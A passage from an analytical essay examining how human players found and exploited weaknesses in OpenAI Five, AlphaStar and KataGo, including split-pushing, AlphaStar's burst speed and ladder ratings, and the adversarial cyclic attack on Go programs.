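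One team won ten games in a row. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams, so at most four of those teams can have won more than once. Engadget reports that three other teams each won three in a row, but that would leave only 23 wins for the remaining 25 winning teams. Perhaps the sources counted teams differently when players changed teams. Twenty-nine teams of five have 145 places, so if only 115 people filled them, some people must have won with more than one team.

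The ten-game streak is the most important result of the Arena. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. The method used for short matches gives a lower bound of 74% on the win rate of a team that wins ten games out of ten. This is a little too favourable to the team, because it counts only the best streak of the weekend and ignores any earlier losses. Even so, the program, which beat nearly everyone, was almost certainly more likely to lose than win against these five people once they had settled on a method.

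The method doesn't seem to have spread before the event ended. Partway through, when no team had yet beaten the program twice in a row, Sputnik International gave its record as 1,923 wins and 9 losses, which is a loss rate of 0.47%. The rate rose to 0.62% over the remaining 5,325 games, but it would have stayed below 0.5% without the ten-win team. These rates are only a rough guide to how much people learned from one another, because the mix of challengers may have changed over the weekend.

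### How the ten-win team played

ONE Esports describes a consistent plan with several parts:

1. The players avoided group fights. They spread out and attacked along different lanes, which Dota 2 players call split-pushing.
2. They killed the program's creeps before these could reach their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes couldn't break in by themselves.
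3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away.
4. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. When the program's main building was exposed, it was slow to defend it, and the team destroyed it quickly.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the other wins in similar terms while the Arena was still running. He said teams slowly built up resources, exploited every weakness they could find, and never gave the program a fair fight.

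The plan worked because it avoided large group battles, which were what the program did best. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on these battles. Earlier in its training, it had fallen far behind whenever the other team avoided fights at the start. It later learned to gather resources when it was losing, but in self-play both teams tended toward group battles, so it probably had little practice against five opponents who refused to fight.

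A commenter on the OG match had argued that the 17-hero pool left out the heroes people needed for this counter. The ten wins show that the counter could work with the available heroes, though it may well have been easier with the full pool.

Some of the weaknesses came from fixed rules that OpenAI's staff had written. Brockman called these scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he thought the program could learn to handle invisibility. If he was right, more self-play might have fixed some of the weaknesses, while others would have needed design changes.

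### What OpenAI concluded

After the event, Brockman said that no one had found the kind of easy exploit that works against human-programmed game bots. The evidence supports this, since the winners were mostly very highly ranked players, and split-pushing for a whole game takes five people who coordinate well. Nothing in the Arena resembled creep pulling in 2017, which one person could do with little skill.

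But Brockman had also asked during the event whether top teams could learn to beat the program consistently, and the ten-game streak suggests that at least one team could. His conclusion about easy exploits leaves that out. He also said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert". That is a lot to infer from one program playing a restricted game for a weekend, especially since a group of players had found a repeatable way to beat it by the end.

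### What a weekend of open play can find

An open test with thousands of teams is good at revealing exploits that are easy to find. If one team in a hundred had been likely to find a simple winning trick, about 30 teams would have found it, and it would have spread through Discord within hours. No such trick emerged, which is evidence that simple ones were rare.

The Arena was much less suited to finding exploits that take skill and preparation. Anyone could enter, and most Dota 2 players are rated far below 6,500, so probably only a small share of the 7,257 games tested the program seriously. The average team played two or three games, and many of those ended early. People played with or against the program for an average of two and a half hours, although one person played for nearly 30. Professional teams normally study an opponent for much longer than a weekend.

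The public also played far less Dota 2 than the program had in training. If every competitive game had lasted the usual 45 minutes, the total would have been about seven months of play. OpenAI Five played that much in under four minutes at its average training rate of 250 years per day. In those seven months of play, people found a reliable way to exploit the weakness that 45,000 years of self-play had left in place. They could do so because they were looking for it and could reason about what the program had failed to do.

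The restrictions also limited players' search for weaknesses, because with only 17 heroes and no illusions or summoned units, they could create fewer unusual situations. The Arena couldn't show how exploitable the program would have been in the full game, a version it couldn't play.

OpenAI then withdrew the program from competition, so the most useful follow-up tests never took place. Other teams could have tried the ten-win team's plan to see whether it worked for players rated 4,000 as well as 6,500. OpenAI could have trained the program against split-pushing and invited the same team back. Instead, in May and June 2019 it trained a new program from scratch, called Rerun, which beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Rerun is the stronger program by the usual measure, but those games don't show whether five people who refused to fight could have beaten it too,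 because OpenAI Five didn't play that way.

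## AlphaStar's matches and its ranking on the public ladder

In 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in ordinary online games under anonymous accounts. Players in OpenAI's Arena, by contrast, all knew they were playing a program. An earlier version of AlphaStar had already beaten two professionals in ten private games. Many viewers thought it had won through superhuman speed, so DeepMind put tighter limits on the program before the online games.

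### Strategy and unit control in StarCraft II

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is usually a game for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources. The players spend these on more workers, new buildings, better technology and an army, and the first to destroy all the opponent's buildings wins. Both players act continuously instead of taking turns. They see only the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is building.

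Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. The Escapist lists the six possible match-ups, including those between players of the same race. Most professionals play one race but have to learn to fight all three.

Players call managing the economy and the army's make-up "macro", and controlling individual units "micro". Good micro can beat a larger army, for example by pulling each damaged unit out of range just before it dies so that it can shoot again. Simple programs had for years been able to do this for dozens of units at once, but they never came close to professional level because their macro was poor.

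StarCraft II has no single best strategy. One type of army beats a second, which beats a third, which may beat the first. In plain self-play, a program can therefore keep cycling through strategies, because it forgets how to beat older versions of itself as it learns to beat the latest one. DeepMind instead trained a league of separate versions of AlphaStar. They first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against one another and against saved older versions.

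### Ten private wins

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later, but DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019 (Korzekwa, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019). DeepMind's announcement that day, *AlphaStar* (2019), called the program the first AI to defeat a top professional and described the matches as free of "any game restrictions".

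All ten games used the same map, and both sides played Protoss. This suited MaNa, whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO could play Protoss at the level of Grandmaster, the top league of the online ranking, but he played Zerg professionally. His five losses are therefore weaker evidence of how AlphaStar compares with professionals than MaNa's five losses.

The players also faced a different agent in every game, so a weakness they noticed in one game might be absent in the next. DeepMind drew the agents from the league, using a mixture that would be hard for the rest of the league to exploit. This was reasonable in a game with no single best strategy, and people vary their plans too. But it means the 10–0 score reflects the strength of the mixture rather than of any single agent. Five wins in five games against MaNa put the lower bound on the mixture's win rate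 against him at about 55%, under the conditions of that match.

### What the winning agents could see

The agents received a list of every unit and building in sight, with details such as health, instead of looking at a screen. They could also give orders anywhere on the map. A person has to keep moving the view to get the same information, as in Dota 2. The agents still couldn't see areas far from their own units.

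Irpan describes one game in which this may have mattered. MaNa built Dark Templars, which are invisible except for a faint shimmer that players often miss. As soon as they came into range, AlphaStar began building units that can detect them. Its data already included the Dark Templars' positions, so it didn't have to notice the shimmer.

DeepMind said the agents switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, about as often as the two professionals did. After the private matches, it also trained an agent that had to move a camera around the map. This agent was almost as strong as an unrestricted one in DeepMind's internal ranking. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than clicking speed, reaction time or the interface.

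The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The internal ranking came from games between programs, which may not exploit the same mistakes a professional would. Comparing agents with and without a camera tests only the effect of the view, so it can't show whether speed mattered.

### Why average APM is misleading

DeepMind's main evidence about speed was actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar averaged about 280, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, so by this average it was slower than the people it beat. Its average delay between seeing something and acting on it was about 350 milliseconds, longer than OpenAI Five's in Dota 2.

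An invented example shows what such averages can hide. Suppose a minute of play includes a fight that lasts five seconds:

| | Actions in the quiet 55 seconds | Actions in the 5-second fight | APM for the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 225 | 50 | 275 |
| Professional | 365, of which 200 have no effect | 25 | 390 |

The professional has the higher actions per minute (APM), but the program gives twice as many orders in the fight. Without wasted actions, the professional's APM falls from 390 to 190, below the program's. The program's orders are also more precise, because it specifies the exact unit and never clicks on the wrong one in a crowd.

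The January limits on AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) still allowed short bursts of very fast play. According to Irpan, DeepMind capped it at 600 APM over five seconds, which is 50 actions, and at 300 APM over a minute. AlphaStar could in principle have used all 50 actions within one second. The game's own counter showed bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM, but these didn't necessarily break the limit, because the counter records some single commands as several actions.

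StarCraft players press many keys to no effect, often to keep their hands warmed up. TLO's figure of 678 actions per minute was especially misleading because his keyboard settings repeated commands rapidly. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note explaining this and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa examined the recordings to see when the bursts happened. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. AlphaStar's five-second peak was 495 APM and MaNa's was 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game.

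To find out how fast people can fight, Korzekwa also studied 15 games between professionals. Their five-second peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM. Excluding wasted clicks and orders unrelated to the fight, Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 450. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times. Each of its wins against him included at least one burst close to or above 500.

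Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that the question was harder than many critics thought. He isn't an expert player, and he had to judge which moments counted as combat. His measuring tool could also be off by a few seconds, which matters when the bursts last only five seconds. Still, the difference he measured is large, and MaNa also attributed AlphaStar's win to its mechanics.

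The fourth game against MaNa showed most clearly that AlphaStar could control its units well enough to succeed with a plan that would be a mistake for a person. AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, basic units that can jump a short distance, while MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat them. AlphaStar attacked with three groups of Stalkers at once, moving each in and out of range, and gradually destroyed every Immortal.

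Irpan was nevertheless impressed by how well AlphaStar judged when to advance and when to retreat. Older programs had used thousands of actions a minute and still lost to good players, so speed alone can't explain AlphaStar's wins, and its decisions must have been good enough for its speed to matter. The wins over MaNa show that AlphaStar could beat a leading professional in one match-up with these advantages, but they are poor evidence that it made better decisions than he did.

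### MaNa's live win

During the January broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against an agent that had to use the camera. He loaded Immortals into a warp prism, a flying transport, and dropped them into AlphaStar's base. When its army came back to defend, he picked up the Immortals and flew out of reach, and he returned when the army left.

The agent repeatedly responded by marching its whole army back and forth instead of leaving a few units at home. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that it also chased the warp prism with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. A single Phoenix could have shot it down. The delay gave MaNa time to build a stronger army while the agent kept making mostly basic units, and he won the final battle.

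GamesBeat covered the same matches under the headline *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match*, which leaves out AlphaStar's loss in the only game that viewers saw live. Rock Paper Shotgun's headline, *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, includes that loss but combines results from agents with different views of the game.

Many people took the loss as proof that AlphaStar needed its unrestricted view. Korzekwa gives three possible explanations: the agent couldn't cope with the camera, it hadn't trained long enough, or it had always had obvious flaws and MaNa had now found one.

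There is some evidence for each explanation. The agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect if the camera was the problem. But it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Those agents had won 94% of their training games against the less trained agents that faced TLO, so another week of training could make a large difference. MaNa had also had five weeks to think about his five earlier games. He said in January that his own style relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions, so he had good reason to look for a different approach.

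A single game can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out chance. Showing the camera's effect would have required a longer series against equally trained agents, some with the camera and some without. The recording does show that this agent had no sensible response to a common kind of attack and didn't find one while the attack continued.

### The stricter version of October 2019

DeepMind published its next AlphaStar results in October 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that could play all three races, with a separate neural network for each.

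| | Private wins, December 2018 | Live loss, January 2019 | Final version on the ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| View | All visible areas at once | Camera | Camera |
| Training | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Players chosen by the online matching system |
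| AlphaStar's result | 10–0 | 0–1 | 61–29 |

AlphaStar could now take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, a limit DeepMind set with advice from TLO. If DeepMind counted actions the same way as in January, this was less than half the old limit. Moving the camera also counted as an action.

TLO said that this version had excellent control but didn't feel superhuman. He had joined the project and co-written the paper, so he wasn't an independent judge, but he could compare it with the earlier version, which had beaten him. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he said that play before DeepMind tightened the limits had been "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and one perfect attack. He saw more varied strategies afterward.

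An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues supports this. They trained smaller versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other programs. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 Elo points, while cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating by 395. Doubling the limit also lowered the rating, by 129 points. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent more of their training on unit control and less on learning different strategies. The experiment used one map and only Protoss, but it's good evidence that the stricter version didn't depend on acting as fast as its limit allowed.

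The camera made more difference. In a test of agents that had only learned to imitate people, the version without a camera beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time, and the version with one won 87%. This shows that a free view of the map was an advantage, but not how much the camera would matter against MaNa.

### Advantages that remained

In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) studied the 90 recordings of the final version and argued that the comparison still wasn't fair. In its games as Protoss, AlphaStar had fewer actions per minute (APM) than its opponents, 200 to 247, but more effective actions, meaning those that changed something, 182 to 154. At one moment in a game, the human player's APM was 461, of which only 48 were effective, while AlphaStar's was 221, all of them effective.

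Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than people's, but its peaks were lower. As Protoss it never exceeded 587 effective actions a minute, while the fastest human burst reached 1,814. The lower peaks were a change from the matches against MaNa, where AlphaStar's bursts had caused most of the complaints.

Liu also called the camera "fake". It hid some information about enemy units outside the view, but AlphaStar could still see and select its own units anywhere on the map. People can select distant units only by assigning them to keys in advance. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but say that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit it, probably because it had learned from human games.

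AlphaStar's advantage in precision is harder to dismiss. In one game, small, fast attackers called Zerglings ran in among its workers. A person would probably have retreated with all the workers, because picking out the injured ones in an overlapping crowd takes too long. AlphaStar fought back, withdrew each injured worker in turn and lost none. Liu suggests giving programs a small error rate, such as 5%, so that they can't rely on perfect control.

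AlphaStar therefore had a modest advantage in some parts of the interface and a disadvantage in others, such as its peak speed. These differences weaken any claim that it had better judgement than its opponents, but they do not change how often it won.

### Games under anonymous accounts

In July 2019 Blizzard invited players in Europe, in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, to take part in the test. The ladder is the game's online ranking system, which pairs players of similar strength and updates their ratings after each game. Players who opted in might face AlphaStar but wouldn't be told when. AlphaStar didn't learn from these games.

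DeepMind tested three stages of training. The first version had only imitated people, and its average rating was above that of 84% of ranked players. The second had also spent 27 days in the league and reached the top 0.5%. After 50 games, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind then spread the final version's games over several accounts so that players wouldn't recognise it.

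The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race. The last column of this table shows the published percentages applied to the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it | Ranked players above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | About 63 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | About 126 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | About 216 |

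DeepMind summarised these results as a Grandmaster rating with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. The Zerg figure reaches 99.8% only after rounding. Grandmaster contains the top 200 players in each region, so AlphaStar was well inside that group as Protoss and near the bottom of it as Zerg.

### What the ladder rating measures

The 61 wins in 90 games don't show much by themselves, because the matching system looks for opponents of similar strength, so even a beginner can win half of their games. The rating is more informative because it accounts for the opponents' strength.

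Blizzard's ratings work much like Elo, but a point is worth about half as much. For players with well-established ratings, Vinyals and colleagues use this formula:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A lead of 200 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 76%. The results of both AlphaStar and strong human players followed the formula closely. DeepMind used it to estimate TLO's rating from his last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with his official rating of 6,336.

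With only thirty games, the formula implies a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points for each of AlphaStar's ratings, so the 213-point gap between its Terran and Zerg ratings could easily be chance. The main result still holds, because even at the bottom of its 95% range, the Zerg rating would be around 5,580, above about 99.5% of ranked players.

AlphaStar was ranked above 99.8% of players, which Smithsonian Magazine misreported as being able to defeat 99.8% of online players. Its final version played only 90 games and lost 29 of them, and the rating formula gives a player rated 200 points below it a 36% chance of winning. The result does support the claim that AlphaStar would usually beat a ranked player in Europe in a single ordinary game.

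### What anonymity removed

Blizzard said AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted to measure it against people's "usual mix of strategies". Anonymity makes the rating better evidence of typical performance. People who know they are facing a program may experiment or try tricks they would never use against a person, and the result then depends on how many do so.

But opponents also couldn't study AlphaStar's earlier games before playing it or return the next day with a plan. Someone who beat it with an unusual method might never face it again, or might not know that the method had worked against AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that matches under these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play.

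*VGC-Bench* (2025) shows how much repeated play can change results in another game, competitive Pokémon. The best program it tested won all five games against an intermediate player and won games against someone who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough successive games. The researchers also trained a separate opponent against each of their four strongest programs, and each opponent ended up winning almost all its games.

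DeepMind had looked for exploits in AlphaStar during training. The league contained main agents, which trained to beat all opponents, and two kinds of exploiter. One kind trained only against the current main agents, to find their flaws. The other trained against the whole league, to find strategies that none of its members could handle. The main agents then trained against both kinds. In a smaller experiment, adding the first kind raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the second raised it to 1,824.

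Even so, exploiters can only fix the weaknesses they find, and the ladder games exposed others. In one game that Liu describes, an opponent used a cannon rush, secretly building defensive cannons beside the enemy's base and then advancing by building more. AlphaStar had learned to attack the unfinished cannon with its workers. But the opponent had placed the cannon in a narrow space between two other buildings, so the workers couldn't attack it effectively, and AlphaStar lost.

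In another game, the opponent defended with Lurkers, invisible units that AlphaStar couldn't attack without a detector. AlphaStar could have built one, but instead it moved its army back and forth for several minutes. This resembles an earlier agent's response to MaNa's warp prism, although the final version had trained for more than six times as long.

AlphaStar was also predictable. Liu found that in 93% of its Zerg games it followed essentially the same plan, building an early second base and then attacking with units called Ravagers. A professional preparing for a match would have found that very useful. After watching the final version, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. This doesn't prove that people could have beaten AlphaStar reliably, but 90 anonymous games are very little evidence that they couldn't have.

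### Testing "without any game restrictions"

DeepMind used this phrase for both versions of AlphaStar, but it's much more accurate for the second. In December 2018, players could use all the Protoss units under the normal rules, whereas OpenAI had banned most of Dota 2's heroes. But they played only one of the six match-ups, on one map. The Escapist objected that this also restricted the human players, who couldn't choose another race. The private wins are therefore evidence only of AlphaStar's ability to play Protoss against Protoss on that map.

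DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), again used the phrase and called the program the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport on those terms. This time the program played all the match-ups. It played on four of the seven maps in the ladder's pool, because Blizzard had changed the pool a few weeks before the test and DeepMind didn't retrain the agents. The ordinary rules allowed this, since human players may also exclude up to three maps.

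The claim that AlphaStar played the full game is therefore fairly strong for one-against-one matches, if it means playing the normal game at Grandmaster level. It doesn't cover team games, maps added later, or playing from a screen. Liu points out that DeepMind's original StarCraft II challenge of 2017 had programs work from images and select units by their position, as people do. AlphaStar received lists of units instead, which made learning much easier.

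### Grandmaster rank and the best players

The final AlphaStar would have been an underdog against TLO by DeepMind's own formula, although the earlier version had beaten him 5–0. Its expected score against a player with his rating of 6,336 was 46% as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. Against a player rated 7,000, these figures fall to 10%, 5% and 2%. They are only estimates, but they show how much stronger a player can be than one who ranks above 99.8% of others.

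In January, DeepMind had rated its camera agent above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard. The final version trained for much longer, but its highest rating on the public ladder was 6,275. The comparison isn't exact, because the final version had stricter limits and more races and maps to learn. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat ratings from games between programs as equivalent to ratings from games against people.

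Some reactions overlooked this gap. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he hadn't expected AI to be "essentially superhuman" at the game so soon. The same article reported that AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player. The ratings better fit the view of Dave Churchill, who studies game-playing AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland. He called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program yet but said it was not close to world-champion level.

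A series against a champion who had time to study AlphaStar's games beforehand would have tested both its strength and its weaknesses. DeepMind instead considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later paper on training agents from recorded games, describes testing against a wide panel of people, including professionals, as perhaps the most informative method but also the most difficult. It used seven fixed computer opponents and reported each agent's Elo rating and a measure based on its worst result against them.

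Other teams also tested their programs against people. The program in *TStarBot-X* (2020) played four players from the top two leagues and lost one match to a Grandmaster. Another program, SCC, beat professionals in June 2020. But Liu estimates that SCC made about 295 effective actions a minute, far more than AlphaStar's 182 as Protoss, and infers from its videos that it didn't use the in-game camera.

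## How amateurs beat KataGo

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that the computer scientist David Wu published in 2019. It learns and plays in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, and amateurs and professionals use it to analyse their games. Anyone can play unlimited games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which DeepMind never let outsiders do with AlphaGo or AlphaStar.

KataGo never played the 2016 AlphaGo, so the evidence that KataGo is much stronger is indirect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates KataGo's strength through a chain of comparisons. The program ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, an early KataGo was slightly better than ELF OpenGo, and later versions were better still. On this estimate, KataGo with 512 visits has an Elo rating of about 4,500, on a scale where the best human player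 had 3,845, which implies an expected score of about 98% against that player. Wang and colleagues also think that recent versions are probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, which beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0.

Such a chain assumes, as Elo ratings do, that playing strength is transitive and that one number per player predicts who will win. The same paper describes a program that beats KataGo but loses to beginners.

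### Training a program to beat one opponent

That program is an adversarial policy, which Wang and colleagues trained as follows:

1. They chose one KataGo network and left it unchanged. The attacker could give this network any board position and see its output, but it could not read the numbers inside the network. It could make only legal moves.
2. They gave the attacker a much smaller network with random starting values. A copy of KataGo's network would have been more likely to turn into another strong Go player than to find a weakness.
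3. The attacker played KataGo over and over. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it ordinary Go. Training rewarded winning, and the margin didn't matter.
4. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A program in self-play assumes instead that its opponent will play as it does.
5. The first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search. Each time the attacker won often enough, Wang and colleagues moved it on to a stronger version, and finally to the strongest network with up to 131,072 visits.

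The predictions in step 4 were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues also tried running a full KataGo search to predict each reply, which was more accurate but far too slow to use against an opponent with many visits.

Anyone with a copy of a Go program has the access described in step 1. Training the best attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. The small amount of training matters because an attacker that had trained for longer than KataGo might simply have become better at Go.

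### The passing trick and the scoring rule

The first successful attack was a trick with passing, which the project's web page *Pass attack* explains. The attacker takes one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win by a huge margin, but it passes instead. The attacker then passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

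The games used Tromp-Taylor rules, which score computer Go games without anyone having to judge which stones are doomed. Empty points count for a player only if no enemy stones border the area. The attacker therefore scored its corner, while its scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring most of its own territory. In a sample of 250 games against KataGo without search, the attacker won 247. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted on average that KataGo would win by about 134 points, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

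Critics objected that people don't score Go this way. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. Some critics also suspected that KataGo was passing early because of settings meant to make it play more like a human. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned those settings off, and that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others.

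The reply is right that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to use, but the critics had a good point that the losses depended on a scoring convention and not on who had the better position. The attack also mostly stops working once KataGo searches a little. The best version of the attacker won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits and 8% with 16, so the attack was no threat to KataGo at full strength.

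Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The first attacker lost every game against the patched version, which was roughly as strong as the original in normal play. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves next in a certain area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these positions.

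### A ring that KataGo fails to save

The attacker that beat the patched KataGo most convincingly used a different method, the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing or on the scoring rule. In Go, a group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty points next to it. In a cyclic attack, KataGo builds a large group that loops around and joins itself, then plays as if the group were safe while it runs out of liberties.

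Wang and colleagues analyse one such game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits:

- **Moves 1 to 19.** The attacker, playing White, made poor opening moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was already over 90%.
- **From move 20.** White started a small group in the upper left that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges, so the centre became Black's.
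- **From move 74.** White began using its "dead" stones to help surround Black. Over the next hundred or so moves, the upper left came to have three layers: a few white stones in the middle, a ring of black stones around them, and white stones around the ring.
- **Move 189.** Until this point Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues think somebody who had played Go for only a few months might have found it. Black had played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 the ring could not escape.

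The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover. In most of the games KataGo loses like this, its estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. When AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, its estimate was also slow to fall, though after a much less obvious move.

The next table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing patch. The attacker itself always used 600 visits.

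| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already well above human level with 4,096 visits per move. With ten million, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer and uses nearly 17,000 times as many visits as the attacker did. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games at that setting. The sample is fairly small, but it puts the one-sided 95% lower bound on the attacker's win rate at about 60%.

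More search helps KataGo. Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, picked ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games came from an older attacker that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final attacker had learned to set its trap further ahead. When it beat KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six in games against weaker search. In five positions from losses at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

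### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu offers a plausible explanation based on KataGo's convolutional neural network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. Such a network could count the liberties of a long chain of stones by passing a running total from one stone to the next. This works if the chain has ends, but on a ring the total can return to its starting point and be added again, so a group with six liberties might seem to have twelve.

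Wu supported this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network. Changing a single stone to break the ring strongly affected a few parts of one layer, although it hardly changed the game.

Large rings in danger are also rare. Wu estimated that they occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network in a more complicated way of counting. In 2023 he was more than 70% confident that this account was roughly right, but he wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum thread, that it was "definitely" not proven.

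In the same thread, Wu said that he had tested several other programs on such positions in about 2020 or 2021, and that all of them made the same error. The weakness was therefore not entirely new, but the attacker added a way to bring about these rare positions in almost every game.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker against two of those programs without training it on them. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should beat any professional. Those rates are low partly because the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Other players have since used the method themselves against several programs, including Sai and FineArt. In separate work, Timbers and others trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program closely related to AlphaGo Zero, and won 65% of games against it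 at 800 visits. AlphaGo may well have had similar weaknesses.

### Why one ranking isn't enough

Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, is a novice at Go. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat the cyclic attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, and beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points both times. The team let the public play the cyclic attacker on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

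This gives a cycle of three players, in which KataGo beats professionals and strong amateurs, they beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, but people expect a game of skill to be different. The Elo formula shows how badly a single number fails here. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of:

400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 623 points

If KataGo's rating is at least 4,500, the attacker's results against it imply a rating above 5,100. That would put the attacker more than 1,250 points above the best human player, yet a novice can beat the attacker.

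The attacker was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attacker did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. It had learned to beat one specific opponent, and when they later retrained it to beat a newer KataGo network, its win rate against the old one fell from 97% to 56%.

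The cycle surprised researchers because Czarnecki and others had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. Self-play partly relies on this. If each version that beats the last is also better against everyone else, a long series of improvements should leave few weaknesses. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training had not come close, because its opponents were copies that misjudged rings in the same way, so nothing in training encouraged them to build rings.

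### Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins

A person can also carry out the cyclic attack, which makes it more relevant to claims about people. Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by somebody outside the team and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

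Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, which puts the lower bound on his win rate at 72%. That is better evidence than most of the famous matches provide. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine further games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

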